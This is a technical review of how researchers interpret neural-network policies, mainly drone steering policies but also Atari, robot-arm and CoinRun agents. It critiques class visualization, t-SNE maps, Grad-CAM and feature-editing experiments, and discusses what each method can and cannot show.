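If cubes appeared darker than their surroundings, the good policy's image for "left" would look much the same whether the drone flew towards cubes or towards any dark area. The simulator had almost nothing else in it, so training gave the policy no reason to distinguish the two. The policy could also use a break in the horizon as a cue, because a cube in front of the horizon hides part of it. Either shortcut would work as long as cubes are the only dark objects around. Luo and colleagues suggest that teams could move policies from the simulator to a physical drone, which would encounter shadows, doorways and parked cars.

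New scenes can distinguish between these rules, which the synthetic image cannot do. Each row of the table below describes a scene with one object on the left and nothing else in view.

| Object on the left | Rule: fly towards dark areas | Rule: fly towards cubes | Rule: fly towards gaps in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cube in front of the horizon | Left | Left | Left |
| Pale cube in front of the horizon | No response | Left | Left |
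| Dark shadow on the ground | Left | No response | No response |
| Dark ball in front of the horizon | Left | No response | Left |

All three rules give the same result for the dark cube, which stands for the training scenes, but the results for the pale cube and the dark ball together distinguish them. A real policy may combine the cues, in which case the probability of "left" would fall partway when one is missing. Such changes are easy to make in the simulator, but Luo and colleagues do not report trying any.

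Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, show why this step matters. They examined how researchers had used attribution maps to explain agents playing Atari games. In 11 papers they found 46 claims based on such maps, and only three of the claims had more direct experimental support. For many of the rest, researchers had reasoned backwards from a bright patch on the map to a concept the agent had supposedly learned.

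Atrey and colleagues then tested several such readings by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a well-known explanation of how trained agents play is that they aim for a tunnel through the wall. The map for one agent was bright at the tunnel, but when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the strength of that brightness depended on where the tunnel was. We wouldn't expect this from an agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

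In Amidar, a maze game, the maps kept highlighting the on-screen score. The researchers replaced it with a fixed number, a falling number, random numbers or a number that kept resetting to zero. The agent's performance dropped by different amounts, but the score's brightness on the maps hardly changed, so the maps gave little indication of how much the score affected the agent. A synthetic image of a dark patch has the same limitation, because it suggests a cue to test but doesn't measure how the cue affects the drone in flight.

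### A flaw that only real frames revealed

Luo and colleagues also made t-SNE maps of frames that the drones had recorded. A t-SNE map starts from a measure of similarity between each pair of frames. For frames xᵢ and xⱼ, they define it as

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the frames, or between lists of features a network extracted from them, and σᵢ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The algorithm places the frames on a plane as points, computes corresponding similarities there, and moves the points until the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible. The calculation doesn't use the actions, which Luo and colleagues added afterwards by tinting frames red for forward, green for left and blue for right.

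The good policy's map contained 625 frames from seven episodes. Most of it looked sensible, with a large red cluster of frames that had a cube in the middle. But two groups of frames with a cube at the left edge had different colours, green in one part of the map and blue in another. Luo and colleagues picked out two frames that looked nearly identical and found that the policy went left in one and right in the other. The raw data showed that the drone had got stuck moving back and forth between left and right.

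Random sampling eventually breaks a loop like this, but it can take many moves. If the move back to the other position has probability 0.95 each time, the drone makes 19 such moves on average before it does something else.

The class images did not reveal this problem. The good policy's image for "right" correctly has a dark area on the right, but the policy can also choose "right" when a cube is at the far left. More searches might not have helped, because a frame can give "right" a probability of 0.9 without being a local maximum, and the search would then move past it to a different image. The fault also lies in a *sequence* of frames. Luo and colleagues found it because the drone had flown into the trap and the camera had recorded the views from inside it.

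The maps have a weakness too, because the chapter doesn't make clear what the tint shows. It speaks of the "predicted" action, but the policies draw actions at random, so this could mean either the action drawn or the most probable one. For the right-and-forward policy, Luo and colleagues take scattered blue frames among the red ones as a sign that something is wrong, since similar frames should lead to the same action. If the tint shows the action drawn, a policy that goes right 20 percent of the time on a certain view will produce scattered blue frames even when its probabilities vary smoothly. If it shows the most probable action, the scattering is more worrying. The loop does not depend on this distinction, because the drone's movements confirmed it.

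### The horizon and the black cube

Luo and colleagues' third method, Grad-CAM, works on one recorded frame and one action. Suppose a convolutional layer produces feature maps A¹, A² and so on. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight, the average effect of its values on the action's probability:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂π(a | s) / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

where Z is the number of positions in the map. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

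heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

On the good policy's frames, the heat map usually highlighted the cube. In one frame, "left" had the highest probability but the drone sampled "forward", and the map for "forward" also highlighted the cube. For the poor policy, the highlights moved from frame to frame without any pattern.

Surprisingly, the cube stayed black for the right-and-forward policy. Luo and colleagues conclude that this policy's decisions depend only on the horizon and not on the cube, even in frames where the drone responded properly to cubes in front or on the right. Yet the class image for "right" has a dark area on the right, and they interpret that image as showing a response to objects there.

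The two findings are compatible if the policy responds to gaps in the horizon. A dark area on the right would then raise the probability of "right" by hiding part of the horizon, and the heat map would highlight the horizon instead of the cube. The pale cube and the dark ball in the table above would test this explanation.

The heat maps may also be misleading. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because these probably belong to other classes. On a drone, a cube on the left may strongly lower the probability of "right", but in the heat map for "right" it comes out black, just like an object with no influence. A black area therefore does not count in favour of the action shown, but it may still affect the policy.

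This cannot explain why a cube on the right stays black when the drone goes right, but the averaging step might. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that averaging can hide places a network uses and highlight places it doesn't. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient before adding the maps together.

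Averaging is especially risky for steering, because a feature should have opposite effects depending on whether it appears on the left or the right. For example, a simple network could compute the score for "right" from two feature maps, one that detects dark patches and one that detects the horizon. Each map has one value for the left of the view and one for the right. Suppose a cube is on the right and the horizon is visible on both sides.

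| | Dark-patch map (left, right) | Horizon map (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Values in this frame | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Effect on the score for "right" | (−2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Average effect, used by Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the Grad-CAM heat map | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Contribution to the HiResCAM heat map | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The dark patch contributes 2 to the score and the horizon contributes 1 in total. The Grad-CAM heat map shows only the horizon, because the dark patch's effects on the two sides cancel out. Someone looking at this map would conclude that the network steers by the horizon and ignores the cube.

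The example shows only that such an error is possible. The cancellation has to be nearly complete to leave the cube black, and it evidently did not happen for the good policy, whose cubes were bright. HiResCAM would be a simple check. Draelos and Carin prove that if the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolution, HiResCAM highlights only places that raise the score. With more layers after the convolutions, this guarantee no longer holds, and covering the cube in a real frame would be a safer test.

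One of the good policy's heat maps highlighted the ground as well as the cube, and Luo and colleagues infer that the policy had learned to use other parts of the scene. But some of the highlighted ground may be spillover from the cube, because Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM often highlights larger and rounder areas than the network really uses.

### Murk with more than one possible cause

The chapter gives three conflicting accounts of the poor policy. In the section on t-SNE, the drone moves only left throughout every episode. In the section on Grad-CAM, all three actions have roughly equal probabilities whatever the camera shows. In the caption to the class images, "forward" is the most probable action, at least for the image computed for that action.

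The t-SNE map contains 400 frames from 15 episodes, or about 27 per episode. If a policy draws each action with a probability of one third, 27 left moves in a row will happen about once in 7.6 trillion episodes. Both accounts can be true if the drone always took the most probable action while Luo and colleagues recorded those episodes, since even a slightly higher probability for "left" would then produce a left move every time. In one of the Grad-CAM frames, "left" is slightly more probable than "right" although the cube is on the right. Luo and colleagues may also have used two different versions of the policy.

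Either kind of policy could produce the murky images. If the logits hardly depend on the picture, no change to the pixels raises any action's probability by much, so the starting noise remains. A policy that had learned to go left with a probability of 0.999 on almost every view would also leave noise, because with every probability so close to 0 or 1, all three searches would barely change the image.

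A policy that has learned nothing needs more training, while one that has locked itself into a single action probably needs to be retrained from scratch. The probabilities on the finished images would distinguish the two. The first policy would give every action a probability near one third, and a policy locked into "left" would give "left" a probability near 1 even on the image computed for "right". A noisy image is weak evidence of bad training, because a poorly tuned search can also produce noise from a good policy. Luo and colleagues had better evidence, since they knew the drone had failed to collect cubes.

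### Was the learning rate too high?

Luo and colleagues attribute the right-and-forward policy's fault to its training. They say the drone happened to succeed early by moving right and forward, and because the learning rate was too high, the updates made "left" so improbable that the policy never recovered. They lowered the learning rate and retrained the policy, which they describe as the remedy.

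The mechanism is plausible because the policy generates its own training data. Once "left" becomes rare, the drone seldom tries it and so has few chances to learn that it would have led to a cube. Luo and colleagues also rescale each episode's discounted rewards to the same spread, which could add to the effect because an early episode with one cube found by luck changes the weights about as much as a later one with three.

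The synthetic images cannot confirm this explanation. They suggest that a response is missing, but an unlucky set of initial weights, too few cubes on the left during training, or a programming error in the left action could each cause that and produce the same nine images.

Experiments on simpler problems show how often a high learning rate causes such a failure. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a task with a repeated choice between two actions, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. They used natural policy gradient, a relative of REINFORCE that makes larger updates after rare actions. At three increasing learning rates, 5, 14 and 22 of 100 runs got stuck on the action with reward 0.

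These figures support Luo and colleagues' suspicion, but one successful retraining is weak evidence for it. If the same percentages applied to the drone, a second run would avoid the trap 78 times in 100 at the highest learning rate and 95 times in 100 at the lowest, so retraining would usually have fixed the policy even without a change in the learning rate.

The baseline matters as well as the learning rate. Many algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before updating the policy. With a low baseline, almost any action the policy takes becomes more likely, even a bad one. In a task with three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues kept the step size the same and changed only the baseline. Some runs with a low baseline settled on the second-best action, while all 15 runs with a high baseline found the best. Luo and colleagues' rescaling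 subtracts the episode's average, which should partly protect against this.

*Small steps no more* (Mei et al., 2025) proves that REINFORCE eventually finds the best action at any constant learning rate in tasks with a single repeated choice, though this can take a long time. In the paper's simulation with four actions, all ten runs succeeded quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best action at a rate of 100, and three in ten were at 1,000. The proof does not cover neural networks or tasks with many steps, so it does not guarantee that the right-and-forward drone would have recovered with more training.

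Luo and colleagues report no repeated training runs at either learning rate. Repeated runs could test their explanation better than a single retraining, because the task is the same on the left and the right. If early luck combined with large updates caused the fault, some runs at the high rate should produce drones that ignore cubes on the right. If every faulty drone ignored cubes on the left, the cause would more likely be an asymmetry in the simulator or the code.

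## A real quadcopter trained to copy a pilot

Kim and Chen computed an image for each command of a physical quadcopter that flew through real buildings, three years before Luo and colleagues' work on a drone in a simulated world that contained little besides cubes. Some of Kim and Chen's synthetic images resemble indoor scenes. Their network had been trained on photographs before it was trained on images of corridors, so it is unclear how much of that resemblance comes from learning to fly.

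### Six commands and a book bag

The quadcopter was a Parrot Bebop, a consumer drone with a single forward-facing camera. It sent its video over WiFi to a laptop, where the network chose one of six commands: Move Forward, Move Right, Move Left, Spin Right, Spin Left or Stop. The drone stayed one metre above the floor. It had to fly through corridors and around corners until it found a particular book bag, and then land.

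An expert pilot demonstrated the task in seven indoor locations. The demonstrations included near-collisions, in which the pilot steered the drone away from a wall. Because the video was noisy, Kim and Chen added a copy of every frame with extra random noise, which doubled the collection to about 175,000 images.

The researchers started with CaffeNet, a classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers that had already been trained on ImageNet photographs. They replaced its last layer with one that had six outputs, then fine-tuned the network by continuing to train it on the drone's frames. They gave the new layer a high learning rate and the older layers a low one, so most of the network changed slowly.

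Kim and Chen tested the drone in five locations, two of which were in the training data. They also put out a box, a book, a bicycle lock and a water bottle as false targets. A trial counted as a success only if the drone found the bag without hitting anything. The drone succeeded in 7 or 8 of 10 trials in each of four locations, and in 3 of 5 trials in the last, a dimly lit place with glass along one side. The lower rate is weak evidence that the drone did worse there, because a drone with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in three or fewer of five trials about a quarter of the time.

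In total, the drone succeeded in 15 of 20 trials in familiar locations and 19 of 25 in new ones. This is decent evidence that what the policy learned works in other buildings. The trials don't show which visual cues the policy used, and Kim and Chen do not report which commands went wrong in the 11 failures.

### What the six images looked like

For each command, Kim and Chen started from a random image and changed it step by step to raise the command's score. To suppress noise, they applied L2 decay (a form of the L2 penalty) and a Gaussian blur after every four steps.

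| Command | Training images | Share of all images | Share of the command's images from location 2 | Synthetic image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move Forward | 91,856 | 53% | 8% | Indoor scenes |
| Move Right | 17,974 | 10% | 22% | Indoor scenes |
| Move Left | 17,594 | 10% | 22% | Indoor scenes |
| Spin Right | 5,350 | 3% | 63% | Nothing legible |
| Spin Left | 5,138 | 3% | 67% | Unclear |
| Stop | 36,632 | 21% | 12% | Features of the book bag |

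Kim and Chen do not say whether the score was the logit or the probability, which affects how to interpret the indoor scenes. The pilot gave all the Move commands in corridors and corners, so corridor-like features could raise several logits together. Maximizing the logit, unlike maximizing the probability, might then produce a corridor for each command even if the corridor did not help the network choose between left and right.

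The paper also argues that the differences between the images verify that the network learned unique features for each command. But even a network that had learned nothing would produce different images for its six outputs, because their weights differ. The differences are evidence of learning only if their content matches the task, as it did when the dark area changed sides in the cube experiment.

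The image for Stop passes this test best. The drone should land in response to the bag, and the flights offer some independent support, since the drone usually reached the bag despite the false targets. But a policy that responded only to the bag's colour could have done the same if none of the false targets had that colour.

### Why the spin images were unclear

Kim and Chen take the unclear visualizations to mean that the network could learn the two spin commands better, and they suggest collecting more examples. This is reasonable, since each spin command makes up only 3% of the data. However, there is slight evidence against it, because Spin Right had 212 more images in the data than Spin Left, yet Kim and Chen found no recognisable scene in its visualization.

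The spin images' lack of variety might matter more than their small number. About two thirds of them came from one location, and two of the seven locations supplied none. If the network learned to spin when it sees details specific to one corner, a few hundred frames from new buildings might help where thousands more of that corner would not.

Turning may also have no single typical view. A drone that should fly forward usually has a corridor receding ahead of it, but one that should spin may be facing a wall, the edge of a doorway or a corner, and its view changes throughout the turn. A search for one best image could blend several of these views or settle on one that people do not recognise. If the real cue is a blank wall close to the camera, even a perfect image would look empty to someone looking for a corridor.

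The pilot's choices may have added to the problem. Near a wall, moving right and spinning right can both make sense, so similar frames may have different labels. The pilot also knew where the route led, which a single frame may not show.

Two experiments could help separate these explanations. Kim and Chen could cut Move Forward to about 5,000 training images and retrain the network. If the synthetic image for Move Forward stayed clear, the number of training images alone would not explain why the synthetic images for the spins are murky. They could also add a mirrored copy of every spin frame with its label swapped, so that a left spin becomes a right one. This would give each spin command 10,488 training images, though still from the same few buildings. They had switched off mirroring because the standard procedure flips the picture but keeps the label.

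Kim and Chen do not give the network's accuracy for each command, so it is only a guess that the unclear image means the network learned to spin poorly. Measuring how often the network agreed with the pilot on new spin frames would test this more directly than looking at the synthetic image.

### Boxes, dotted lines and a matching photograph

Kim and Chen's synthetic images contain several scenes at once. To help readers find them, Kim and Chen drew boxes around two well-defined scenes, cropped them, and traced the main lines with red dots. They put the most similar-looking training photograph beside each crop.

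One advantage of this procedure is that a reader can see exactly which part of the image supports the interpretation and can disagree with it. Another is that the procedure can fail, as Kim and Chen reported it did for Spin Right.

But the same steps make it easy to find what one expects. Someone who knows that an image was computed for Move Forward will look for a corridor, and drawing a few converging dotted lines over vague shapes can make them look like one. The photograph adds less support than it seems to, because almost any corridor-like smudge will probably resemble at least one of the 175,000 frames.

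A computer could choose the matches instead, by finding the 100 training frames whose features in the network are closest to those of the synthetic image. The commands attached to these frames would be informative after accounting for how common each command is. Since 53% of all frames are labelled Move Forward, finding that label on 53 of the 100 matches would be no better than chance.

Cropping also discards position in the image, which is essential for steering. Kim and Chen cut a small corridor out of a larger image and set it beside a full camera frame. The two scenes look alike, but the network might not output the same command for both. Running each crop through the network at full size would test this.

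They also made saliency maps, a kind of attribution map, for the 50 highest-scoring frames of each command. The maps mostly highlighted edges, which is compatible with almost any account of the policy, since corridors, doorways and book bags all have edges. The highest-scoring frames are also the easy cases, so they may reveal little about the views in which the drone hit a wall.

### Photographs already in the network

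The pretraining may explain why these images look more like scenes than the dark patches from the cube experiment did. A class visualization search can only produce patterns that the network's filters respond to. CaffeNet's filters had learned textures, corners and parts of objects from photographs, and the low learning rate probably preserved much of this. The cube drone's network learned in a bare simulator, where detecting dark patches was enough to earn a reward.

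This is an inference, since neither study compared a pretrained network with one trained from scratch on the same frames. The two drones also differed in many other ways. Kim and Chen's network was larger, and it learned from a pilot's commands and colour video of real buildings instead of rewards and greyscale simulator frames.

If the inference is right, a more realistic image doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. Some of the bag-like features in the Stop image may come from pretraining, because backpacks are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A simple control would be to compute the six images before fine-tuning, while the new last layer still has random weights. Any scenes that appeared then could not have come from the pilot's demonstrations.

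### How researchers explain drone policies now

Class visualization does not seem to have become common in drone research. A literature search for class visualization and activation maximization found no use on a drone steering policy after Luo and colleagues' in 2018, although *SALVE* and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* show that researchers still use the technique on image networks. Recent work on drones mostly explains the network's decisions on real or simulated observations, or has the network predict quantities that people can check.

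Attribution maps have long been used to study drone networks. *Deep Drone Racing* (2018) used Grad-CAM to argue that a racing network relied mostly on the gates rather than the background. *Explainable AI and monocular vision for enhanced UAV navigation in smart cities* (Javaid, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews drones that navigate with one camera. It discusses saliency maps and Grad-CAM alongside LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a decision.

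Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation*, applied SHAP to a small convolutional policy in AirSim, the simulator from the cube experiment. The policy's input was optic flow, the apparent motion of objects across the view, which bees also use to navigate. They trained four agents independently, and in all four the edges of nearby obstacles mattered most. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one network. Neither class visualization study reports such a check. The maps use only the size of each contribution, not its sign, so they do not show whether an edge on the left pushed the drone left or right.

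Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, used Grad-CAM to compare two policies that fly a drone using depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. The maps for their own policy highlighted small obstacles more strongly. Among obstacles 1 to 5 centimetres wide, that policy reached the goal without a collision in 77% of flights, compared with 30% for the other policy. The maps are consistent with this result but add little to the evidence for it, which comes from thousands of simulated flights.

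Other researchers display attention weights, the values a network computes to weight each part of its input. The drone in *Omni-IGN* (2026) has four cameras and a photograph of the place it should reach. In one real flight, the forward camera's weight rose to 62% as the drone approached its goal, compared with 25% under equal weighting. The weights show which camera the network emphasised, but not which object in that camera's view.

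*End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) shows, patch by patch, which parts of the current view the network matches with parts of the goal photograph. The maps come from a single attention head, one of several units that compute attention weights in parallel. The researchers picked it from those they inspected because its responses were well localised. The choice resembles Kim and Chen's boxes. It shows that an interpretable head exists, but not how much the policy depends on it. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of a robot arm, is more cautious, using maps of internal activity as a simple check and explicitly not as a formal explanation of the policy.

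Another approach translates a policy's internal state into physical quantities. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained a racing drone whose network also estimates its position, speed and properties such as maximum motor speed. In simulation, the position estimates typically had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 centimetres. *MAD* (2026) similarly has a drone's network predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied and which are visible. Anyone with the true values can measure the error in these outputs, which is an advantage over a synthetic image.

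The drone's policy may make little use of a quantity even if an accurate estimate of it can be read out of the policy. Verraest and colleagues found that in some training runs, the policy estimated the drone's properties less accurately but did not fly much worse.

The design of newer policies may partly explain why class visualization is absent. Hong and colleagues' policy outputs accelerations and a turning rate instead of choosing a command such as "left". Besides the depth image, it uses a summary of past frames, the drone's motion and the direction of the target. A researcher could still search for the depth image that produces the sharpest left turn, but would first have to fix the other inputs, and a different target or memory could produce a different image.

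The most similar recent work in aviation concerns object recognition rather than steering. In *Towards Explainability of UAV-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification*, a NASA study, Dolph, Tran and Allen used DeepDream, which starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever activates a chosen part of the network. They suggest that runways appearing in the image for "airplane" could reveal that a classifier had only seen aircraft on the ground, but the study does not demonstrate such a discovery.

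## The same method on game, robot-arm and platform-game policies

Kim and Chen, and Luo and colleagues, each examined a single drone task, so their readable images could be typical of learned policies or exceptions. Researchers have also computed synthetic inputs for agents that play Atari games, for simulated robot arms and for an agent that plays a platform game. Like the cube drone, these agents learned from images through reward, but most of the synthetic images for layers beyond the agents' first layers were much harder to read.

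### A submarine in an image for low reward

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) presents agents trained with seven learning algorithms on 55 Atari games, and synthetic inputs computed for two of the algorithms, DQN and Rainbow. DQN outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates how much reward will follow that action. Rainbow, a later variant, outputs probabilities for many possible amounts of reward. Neither algorithm assigns probabilities to actions.

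To let the network detect motion, the agents' input stacks the last four screens, each in greyscale and 84 by 84 pixels. The search therefore adjusted 28,224 brightness values at once, starting from noise and shifting the stack by a few pixels between steps. For some images, Such and colleagues added a total variation penalty and an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute pixel values, which pushes pixels that don't affect the score to zero.

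In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. Such and colleagues computed an image for the first output unit of each network. Rainbow's image seemed to show the submarine's position and the seabed, but they could not interpret DQN's, whether the search raised or lowered the Q-value.

Although Rainbow's image is readable, it doesn't show what makes the agent choose an action. The unit stands for a low reward, so the search was for a scene in which the network predicts a poor score. The equivalent for a drone would be a view from which it is unlikely to collect any more cubes, and this would not show a developer which way the drone would turn.

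Like a logit, an action's Q-value can be high without being much higher than those of the other actions, which may help explain why DQN's image is unreadable. Suppose the Q-values for left and right are 10.2 and 10.0 in a safe scene, and 2.3 and 2.0 in a dangerous one. Maximising the Q-value for left will favour the safe scene, even though left leads by more in the dangerous one. Maximising the difference between the two Q-values would avoid this.

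Visualizing hidden units gave mixed results. The first layer seemed to detect edges. In Pong, third-layer images contained vertical lines and small ball-like objects, and one Rainbow unit in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, seemed to respond to the lanes. To check some of these impressions, Such and colleagues found the patches of real screens that activated a unit most.

For one Rainbow unit in Seaquest, the synthetic image contained objects that blinked from frame to frame. Patches from real screens showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was blinking because it was about to run out of oxygen. Another unit's synthetic image was unclear, but the real patches showed that it responded most when the submarine was nearing the surface. A year later, *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) also reported that common visualization techniques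 often gave poor results when applied directly to such agents.

### Robot arms and a red ball

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach for a red ball. For half of the agents, the simulator randomised the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every step, so that the agents would depend less on how one particular scene looked. Some agents also received readings from the arm's joints. For each combination of these conditions, the researchers trained five agents and computed images for the best one.

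The search started from noise in a 64-by-64 colour frame. In each of 20 rounds, the computer randomly rescaled, shifted and blurred the image, then took a gradient step of length 0.1 and clamped the result. The step length covers all 12,288 colour values together, so 20 steps can change the values by at most about 0.018 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A few pixels could change much more, but such a short search may stop well before reaching a maximum.

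In the first layer, the images showed edge detectors. In the second, agents trained with randomised visuals mostly had detectors resembling the red ball with a blue-green surround. Dai and colleagues also visualised the policy's outputs, using the unit for the largest positive movement in each direction. Those images had structure across the whole frame, but it was "largely uninterpretable". Red dominated the images for Fetch agents trained on fixed visuals, while those for agents trained on randomised visuals had a wider range of colours.

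Setting the joint readings and the network's memory to zero while optimising the image may have contributed to this. The memory carries information from frame to frame, and zero could be far from any value it normally holds. For that reason, the researchers replaced the memory with its average value in a separate experiment. Even with this gentler change, the success rate of Fetch agents with randomised visuals and no joint readings fell from 98% to 66%. An image computed with the memory at zero may therefore show what the policy responds to in a state it never enters during a task.

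One interpretation in the paper also shows how easy it is to read an explanation into an unclear image. Dai and colleagues report that only two of a Fetch agent's three outputs responded strongly to visual input. They say these two control the rotating base and the elbow, the most important joints for reaching. But by their own description, Fetch's three outputs move the gripper along three axes, and only Jaco's outputs control individual joints.

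A filter can also be important to the network even if its synthetic image is unremarkable. One first-layer filter in a Jaco agent had an almost black image and seemed to do nothing. When the researchers switched it off, the agent's success rate fell from 81% to 72%, or 11 fewer of the 125 test targets. They concluded that activation maximization cannot properly measure a filter's importance. The black image might still be correct, because a filter with negative weights and a positive bias (a constant added to its output) responds most strongly to a black frame.

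To test whether the red detectors would draw the arm to any red object, Dai and colleagues added a red cube to the scene. Jaco agents trained on fixed visuals then reached the ball in about 27% of tests, down from 99.5%, while a blue ball had a smaller effect. Fetch agents trained with randomised visuals still reached the target in 91% to 96% of tests. However, when the researchers moved the cube among nine positions, the best of these Fetch agents succeeded only about half the time. Their second-layer images resembled the red ball but did not show how much a red cube would distract them, or in which positions.

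### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the player runs and jumps past saws, lava and enemies to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the level. In 2020, researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers to play it from single colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels. The network failed about 1 level in 200. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions, and a value that estimates its chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for delay.

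The CoinRun study searched for images that activated its network's neurons and compared them with images from GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Only the first layers gave comparable results. In an intermediate layer, GoogLeNet's images had detailed patterns, while CoinRun's were featureless clouds of colour. The comparison used hidden neurons instead of actions, so it is only indirect evidence about images like the drone's. But the gradient for an action passes through the same layers on its way to the pixels, so whatever spoiled the images for hidden neurons would probably spoil those for actions too.

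The team tried several ways to improve the images. They tried more and less jitter, but left out rotation and scaling because a rotated or enlarged CoinRun frame is no longer valid. They penalised strong activations in the first layer, which reduced the areas of extreme colour but didn't help otherwise. They also tried maximising combinations of neurons and matching the pattern of activity that a real frame caused.

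They then retrained the network with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects, added noise to the frames, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs designed to cause errors. None of this noticeably improved the images. Dai and colleagues got slightly better results from varied visuals. Their randomised agents had more structured images in the hidden layers, but the images for the policy's outputs stayed unreadable.

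### What real frames revealed in the same network

The team had more success with frames recorded while the agent played. They ran a few thousand through the network and used non-negative matrix factorization to find groups of feature maps that tend to be active together. For each group, they displayed the patches of the frames that activated it most. Some groups responded to coins, others to saws, the edges of platforms, or enemies moving right. A related analysis, based on how much each feature map contributed to the value, also found a group for enemies moving left.

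This method can only return things that occur in the game, so it would miss a strange trigger that never appeared in the recorded frames. A patch that shows a coin may also show a wall, and the network may be responding to the wall.

To check their interpretations, the team edited the network's weights to remove its response to one feature at a time and ran each version on 10,000 levels. Removing the saw feature raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76%, but losses to enemies hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. It also raised losses to enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%, though enemies can change direction.

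The edits are much stronger evidence than the pictures alone, because they show that the features affect what the agent does. The original network must also have detected saws in some way that the patches did not reveal, because it lost 32.20% of levels to saws when the researchers made them invisible, far more than the edited network lost to visible ones.

### How a shortcut can produce a cloud

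The CoinRun team suspect that the game requires little visual skill. A network can recognise each object from a small arrangement of pixels, which works on the narrow range of frames that the game produces. The search can leave that range, where this shortcut may behave unpredictably.

To see how this could happen, suppose a coin-detecting network scores the colour of each pixel as 2r + g − 3b, where r, g and b are the pixel's amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1.

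| Colour | (r, g, b) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold coin | (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) | 1.9 |
| Brown wall | (0.5, 0.35, 0.2) | 0.75 |
| Grey saw | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0 |
| Pure yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |

If nothing else in the game scores above 1.5, the detector finds every coin without using shape, and the patches of real frames that activate it most will all show coins. A search that starts from grey increases red and green and reduces blue until all three reach their limits, producing a flat area of pure yellow. This synthetic image correctly shows that the detector responds to a colour, although the real frames suggest that it detects coins.

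This could also explain why the team's clouds tended to contain extreme colours, in which each of the three amounts is either 0 or 1. A score that just adds up colour values always reaches its maximum at such a colour. The team left the cause open. This explanation can only be part of the answer, because a real network combines many filters.

Several of the team's observations fit their account. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to lie beside a wall, and the network apparently responded to it as if it were a coin. In another, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for over 80% of the total influence on the value, as we would expect if the value depended mainly on small arrangements of pixels. The feature that responded to coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the frame, which the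 game uses to display the agent's speed. A synthetic image for that feature could therefore mix coins with the white square.

### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun team also proposed a more general explanation, the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will tend to develop features people can interpret if, and only if, its training was varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. The reasoning is that variety stops a network from memorising particular scenes, so it has to learn features that work in new ones. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects in each game level but draws the objects in only a few ways. In line with the hypothesis, the interpretable features were about objects, and the team found most of them in the third of the five convolutional layers.

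To test this, the team trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers scored eight features of each network on how consistently each feature picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The figures below are averages over the two networks and, for the feature scores, over both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features scored as interpretable | Range of the four scores |
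|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The share of interpretable features rises sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels. Below 1,000, training on more levels makes the networks better at new levels but does not raise the share of interpretable features. Every network completed over 99% of the levels it had trained on, so these differences did not show up in training performance.

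The researchers scored the features without being told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because a network that had memorised its levels produced a smoother graph of the value. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate it. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

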